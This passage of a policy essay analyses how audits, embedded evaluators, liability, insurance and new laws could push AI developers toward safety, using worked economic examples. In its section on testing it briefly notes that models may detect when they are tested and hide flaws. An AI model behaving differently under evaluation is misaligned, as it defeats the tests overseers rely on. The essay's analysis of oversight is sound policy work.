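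Public reports have a drawback too, because staff may speak less frankly. AI evaluators could keep their reports confidential, as INPO does, if they sent them not only to the company but also to an outsider with as much influence over developers as the nuclear insurer has over utilities. Even then, some reports might not arrive. In Gujarat, the regulator was meant to receive every plant's report, but each year at least a quarter of the plants in the study filed none. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

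### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

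Evaluators who work inside a company all year could see things that testers miss when they receive a finished model. An evaluator with access to the records could have asked about OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal as soon as the security team recorded it, about four weeks before the company told the government. But the evaluator could not have reported the breach before the security team recorded it without searching the logs.

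Embedding outside evaluators may also weaken the kind of pressure to stay silent that unnamed OpenAI employees alleged in the case of the German wiki, because the evaluators would not depend on OpenAI for promotions or shares. But they would need a clear right to speak publicly, or at least to a regulator, or they too would be unable to disclose what they knew.

Sanger (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord also committed to embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle. He compares them with the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites, but notes that those inspectors come from countries around the world. A developer that picks its own embedded evaluators has much more control over who watches it.

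Progress since September has been hard to see from outside. METR and Redwood's October report described a pilot from earlier in the year, so it does not show that either company has kept the new promise. In early December, the accord's signatories were still working towards a year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors, and a company could meet it without giving the auditors a desk.

Critics have doubted the plan from the start. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press, which wrote the Los Angeles Times article, that outside auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the details. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies in one country agreeing on the standards. He competes with those companies, but his point would also apply if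 the evaluators were fully independent, because they would still pass a developer that met a weak standard.

Working alongside a developer's staff could also make evaluators less independent over time. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat more hopeful, since auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about a day at a plant per visit. An evaluator who shares an office with the people she is judging, and perhaps hopes to work with them one day, faces a stronger pull toward leniency.

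Developers could copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the evaluators, and have a second team repeat some of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit AI companies' complicated systems. But few people can do this work, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. The arrangement would also be voluntary, so a developer could end an evaluator's access, whereas a Gujarat plant that refused an audit risked losing its electricity.

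### Honest auditors without a reliable test

Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution with standard equipment and compared the result with a legal limit. The main problem was that many of them did not report what the equipment showed. No comparable instrument exists for AI models, so even an honest auditor could be unable to say whether a model was safe. Anthropic, for example, could not determine from its biological tests how dangerous its own models were.

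Suppose that 20% of new models contain a dangerous flaw, and that a test never raises a false alarm but misses some of the flaws. A pass then means very different things depending on how good the test is:

| Share of flaws the test catches | Chance that a model that passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 11% |
| Three-quarters | 6% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% |

For many of the worst risks, nobody knows which row applies. To measure how many flaws a test misses, researchers need another way to find them, and for rare or new dangers they may not have one. The problem is worse if models can detect when they are being tested, because a test that catches most flaws in the laboratory could then miss most of those that appear in real use.

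A weak test has the same effect on a company's incentives as a lenient auditor. In the example at the start of this section, companies make the safe product only if auditors catch more than three-quarters of less safe products. If the best available test catches half, companies will make the less safe product even if their auditors are incorruptible.

Re-checks would not solve the problem either. They exposed false reports in Gujarat because the engineers could measure the same pollutants independently. Two AI evaluators who ran the same flawed test would agree and both be wrong. Paying them for agreement, as Gujarat's accuracy bonus in effect did, could even discourage them from trying a new test that gave a different result. Re-checks would still catch an evaluator who skipped the work, but finding a blind spot requires a different kind of test. Tabassi therefore wants companies to keep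 investing in "scientifically valid" ways of testing and measuring their models.

Auditors can establish some facts without testing whether a model is safe. They can check whether a developer ran the evaluations it described, kept its monitoring on, and reported the incidents in its logs. They could find out what OpenAI counts towards the "low double-digit percentage" of computing power it says it devotes to alignment. They could also confirm that a training run had stopped, which a rival cannot see from outside a data centre.

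Such checks would help most with promises about conduct. If Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to pause when the other did, an evaluator embedded at each company could tell the other company whether the pause was real, without needing to know how dangerous either model was. Customers would learn less, because a company can follow its procedures and still cause as much harm as before, as the chemical industry found when it certified its members' management systems.

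## Do liability, insurance and the threat of law make up the shortfall?

An auditor can expose a careless developer but, unlike liability law, cannot make it pay for the harm it causes. In the two-developer example, if the winner expects an accident to cost it more than about 222, neither developer gains by being careless while the other is careful. Above about 333, each developer will be careful whatever the other does.

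### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose the winning developer can pay at most 150, including its prize, before it goes bankrupt. A court may award the victims 1,000, but the developer will lose only 150. Against a careful rival, a developer can expect 56 from going fast and about 46 from being careful, so it goes fast. Its rival does the same, and each can expect 35. Higher damages would change nothing, because neither developer could pay them.

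Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as if it were only $30,000, so he takes too little care and may also take up activities he should avoid. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

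The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if he took less than proper care, than under strict liability, where he pays for any accident he causes. In the example from Shavell's book, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. If the injurer has only 40, moderate care reduces his expected payments under strict liability from 6 to 4, which saves him less than the care costs. Under negligence, the same care removes his liability and saves him 6, so he takes care even though he could pay for less than half of the harm.

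A negligence rule helps less in a race, because taking care lowers a developer's chance of winning. If a careful winner paid nothing for an accident, mutual care would be stable once a fast winner expected to lose more than 187.5, but a developer that can pay only 150 cannot lose that much. The rule also gives a careful developer no reason to ask whether it should build the system at all, because strangers would bear the remaining risk.

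### Harm that is hard to trace or slow to appear

A rich developer may also expect to pay too little. Victims might be unable to prove which model harmed them, or the harm might appear many years later. The table shows the cost a developer would expect from an accident that does 1,000 of harm, if it discounts future costs at 12% a year.

| Circumstances | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| It pays in full at once | 1,000 |
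| It has only 150 | 150 |
| Victims prove their case one time in five | 200 |
| It pays in full after ten years | 322 |
| It pays after ten years, and victims have an even chance of proving their case | 161 |

The first case is the only one in which each developer will be careful whatever its rival does. A ten-year delay by itself leaves the developers in a stag hunt, where each does best to be careful only if the other is careful too. In the remaining three cases, both go fast.

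Proof is easiest when a company's product harms its own user and the company has kept the records. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself, and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

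The victim of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove a case. He would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and could not have done the same with another. The developer could also blame the attacker. Responsibility is also unclear when a business adapts a developer's model for its own customers. Tsoy assumes that the developer is not liable then, because the developer does not fully control how the business trains and uses the model.

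Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) agree in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such problems weaken any system that makes developers pay only after harm occurs. They think this strengthens the case for acting before release, for example by requiring tests or insurance.

### Can insurers make developers careful?

A developer with assets of only 150 has little reason to insure itself against a loss of 1,000, because about 85% of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell finds that an injurer who cares only about his average wealth will never buy insurance if his assets are worth less than the harm he might cause. A government that wants such injurers to be insured therefore has to require insurance.

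Suppose that insurance is compulsory and that insurers charge a premium equal to the expected harm. If the prize for winning the race is 100, a careful winner would pay a premium of 50 and keep 50, while a fast one would pay 200 and lose 100. Even a developer with few assets would then be careful, because the premium is due before any accident and the developer can't avoid it by going bankrupt afterwards.

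This works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a fast one. If it charged both a premium of 50, the winner would keep 50 either way, and each developer would go fast to improve its chance of winning. The insurer would then collect 50 for cover that cost it 200 on average. It could raise the premium to 200, but no developer would pay that for a prize of 100. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance can be worse than none when insurers cannot observe care. His example is a company with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, the company would have some reason to take care, because its own $200 million would be at risk.

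In 2025, major insurers tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which Guerreiro and colleagues see as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Insurers might also refuse cover because they cannot tell how careful a company has been, or because they fear too many claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing 100 in a year. If their losses are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year, or 1,000 in total. If they all use the same AI model and one flaw would hit them all, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims, or 100,000 in total. The average annual loss is the same, but an insurer with 10,000 in reserve would survive almost any year in the first case and would fail as soon as the flaw hit in the second. AI may be closer to the second case because, as Choi and colleagues note, many systems share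 a few underlying models.

Insurers have faced a new and poorly understood technology before. In 1894, with insurers' support, the engineer William Merrill set up a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment for fire risk. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which writes safety standards and lets manufacturers put its mark on products that pass. Insurers could then look for the mark instead of inspecting every lamp and wire. The tests also helped buyers, who could not judge the wiring themselves.

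Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check whether a company has installed a safety device than how well it trains its staff. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is somewhat like a device, because an insurer could send it test requests. A decision to release a model despite a doubtful test result is more like the behaviour that insurers struggle to observe. An insurer that wanted to price a developer's risk would need to know:

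- how often each kind of failure happens, and how much harm it does
- how much each safeguard reduces that harm
- how many of its customers one failure would affect
- whether the developer keeps its safeguards running after it has bought the policy.

Fire insurers could learn the first two from thousands of fires. AI insurers might do the same for chatbots that give customers wrong information, but a catastrophe that has never happened has produced no claims to learn from. The nuclear utilities' insurer learns from the industry's own inspectors which plants are run carefully. Insurers of AI developers would need similar access.

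Governments could instead let only companies with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity, but this is a blunt rule. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected loss. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), makes the same objection to both policies. In AI, either policy would favour the largest developers.

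Courts could also hold a developer's parent company or controlling shareholder responsible. Shavell's 1986 article suggests that holding another party responsible can reduce risk if that party has assets to lose and some control over what the injurer does.

### Restraint that forestalls a law

Companies may also take care because they fear a new law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which appeared in a journal in 2000, modelled this with pollution as the example:

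1. Companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do campaign, the companies lobby against them.
3. The companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Companies can prevent a campaign for a law by cleaning up just enough that the campaign would no longer be worth its cost to the public. To apply this to safety with made-up numbers, suppose each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public and costs the companies more than the last. A campaign would cost the public 15 and the companies 10, and would produce a law requiring six units.

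| | Units of safety | Public's gain, less campaign costs | Companies' costs, including lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of a law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just enough voluntary safety to prevent a campaign | 4.5 | 45 | 10 |
| Campaign and law | 6 | 45 | 28 |
| Best for everybody together | 10 | 100 | 50 |

The threat raises safety from 0 to 4.5, and the companies save 18 by avoiding the fight. The public is no worse off than if it had won its law. But safety is still less than half the optimal level, and lower than the law would have required. In their fuller model, Maxwell and colleagues similarly find that a political contest produces a law that is too weak, and that voluntary action can leave pollution control even further from the social optimum. But under certain conditions, both sides are better off than if they had fought, because they save the costs of the contest.

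The amount of voluntary safety depends on how easily the public can campaign. If a campaign cost the public 40 instead of 15, companies could prevent it with only two units of safety. If it cost more than 60, the public would never campaign and the companies would do nothing. In the full model, campaigning can also be so easy that companies find it too expensive to satisfy the public in advance and prefer to take their chances in the political contest.

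Each company would prefer that the others exercise the restraint needed to forestall a law. So Maxwell and colleagues find that companies acting together can forestall a law in some cases where companies acting separately would not. They conclude that antitrust policy should let an industry coordinate its voluntary pollution cuts. The argument is weaker for agreements to delay AI models, because customers would lose something from the delay as well as gain.

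The three economists studied 17 toxic chemicals that no government rule limited at the time. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, to measure the threat of regulation in each state. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

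Clean states might attract environmentalists, which would produce the same pattern. To allow for this, the economists predicted each state's membership from facts such as its residents' education and voting, and the link remained when they used these predictions instead of the actual figures. But education and voting might affect pollution in other ways, for instance through customers or local newspapers, so the study cannot show that fear of a law explains the whole link. Factories also had to start reporting their releases publicly in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues cite research finding that the companies whose shares fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors may have worried about future laws, but they may also have disliked waste or bad publicity.

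Fear of regulation could help explain why members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other chemical companies in those years. A state or federal law would have applied to all of them, so companies outside the programme had the same reason to improve.

The model assumes that companies cannot undo their voluntary measures once the threat has passed, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite its safety framework. Anthropic cited governments' slowness as one of its reasons for loosening its framework in February 2026, as we would expect if the threat of law had been supporting its commitments. The model also assumes that the public can see how much companies have done. If outsiders can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one, a developer may be able to forestall a law with measures that only look safe.

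### Why a simple tax on harm can fail

Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a company does to others, so that the company counts that harm as its own cost, much as it would under full liability. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the tax works when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. It fails when the developer is more optimistic and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

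Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer 100 but might do 1,000 of harm, ignoring any gains to users. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, while the developer thinks it is 5%. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 50, so it releases the model. The regulator expects 200 of harm and would have stopped the release. They reach different decisions because the developer sincerely thinks harm is less likely, not because it is trying to avoid paying.

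The regulator could multiply the tax by four, so that this developer expected to pay 200. But a developer that shared the regulator's view would then expect to pay 800, so it would hold back a model that earned 300, even though the regulator would want it released. The right tax therefore depends on what each developer believes, but if the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic, because optimists would have to pay more.

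An up-front charge of 200, based on the regulator's own estimate, would solve this small example but not the problem in the paper, where a developer also decides how many people try a model before full release. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it sees more value in the trial than the regulator does and exposes too many people. To correct this, the regulator would again need to know how optimistic the developer was.

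Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI model to everyone or only to a limited number of people. After a limited trial, it reviews the results and either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly. In their model, the rule works even when developers cannot pay for all the harm, whereas a tax on past harm does not.

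The result depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism were justified, the regulator would keep useful products from the public. The three economists say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two do not disagree much, and courts can enforce the damages. The trial must also reveal the danger, and the developer must be able to undo the release. If it can't, the regulator can only permit or forbid the model at the start. A flaw that models hide during tests would get through the first stage as easily as it would get past an auditor.

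Their model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition. Choi and colleagues found that even well-chosen liability may not stop competitors from releasing too early. A limit that bound every developer would also remove the reward for releasing first, at least among the developers the regulator could reach.

### What the new laws require

The table lists the main duties that three laws place on frontier developers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

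| | What developers must disclose | Outside checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents to regulators, and a public summary of training data | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No compulsory audit, but developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
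| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the EU's approach close to the one they recommend, because the AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials. They say the United States relies more on courts and existing law after harm has happened. The two state laws add duties that apply before any harm, but these mostly concern disclosure.

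California's law makes frameworks less voluntary by allowing the state to penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. The state does not decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict one. A judge could also use published frameworks to work out what a careful developer would have done.

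A fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of the $1.25 trillion at which investors were valuing OpenAI in late 2026, so it could not by itself outweigh the value of a lead. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, and a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could have to pay $600 million. But a fine deters only if the developer expects regulators to detect the breach and impose something near the maximum.

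None of these laws sets a general minimum level of safety the way an emissions limit does for a factory. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum raises investment in safety, whether it applies to the developer or to the businesses that use its product. But a strict minimum reduces their profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. That result covers everyday errors. If the risk is catastrophic, the purpose of the rule might be to keep a developer out of the market.

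### Why do developers ask for rules?

Some leaders of AI companies have called for stronger regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they don't have to be acting in the public interest to do so, because a rule that binds everyone eases the pressure to keep up. In the two-developer example, neither would slow down alone, but both would vote for a law that made them both careful.

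A less flattering explanation is that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose a law costs every developer 10 a year in reports and legal advice. A company that earns 500 will lose only 2% of its earnings, while one that earns 8 will have to close. If the large company then wins customers worth 15, it gains 5 overall. Innes and Sam (2008) mention a similar motive in environmental policy, where a company may cut its pollution to encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs.

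The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned of the same danger. A company could also support a mild law to prevent a stricter one, a version of the strategy that Maxwell and colleagues describe.

A developer can have more than one of these motives, and driving out small rivals might even make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of firms can improve welfare in some circumstances. Customers could still pay for it through higher prices and less choice. What a developer says about its motives is weak evidence, but the details of the rules it supports are more informative:

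| Evidence | If it wants common restraint | If it wants to burden smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Its closest competitors and itself | Small companies too |
| Main cost to the developer | Some of its own speed | Paperwork that it can easily afford |
| Inspections and penalties | Strong enough to stop a large rival from cheating | Strong enough to trouble a small one |
| Response to an exemption for small companies | Accepts it if they are far from the frontier | Opposes it |

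California's law looks more like common restraint by the first test, since its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed in September 2025. The endorsement is evidence that Anthropic didn't want to burden start-ups, but only weak evidence that it wanted restraint, because it already published a safety framework and the law did not require it to slow down.

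A developer would reveal more about its motives by supporting or opposing a rule that would delay its own next model, with inspectors who could enforce the delay. Researchers could also compare its public requests with the amendments its lobbyists seek, and see whether it still supports a rule once it has taken the lead. A developer that wants common restraint should accept such a rule when it is ahead, provided its rivals are close enough to make it race, whereas one that wants to burden smaller rivals should lose interest once the rule burdens it more than them.
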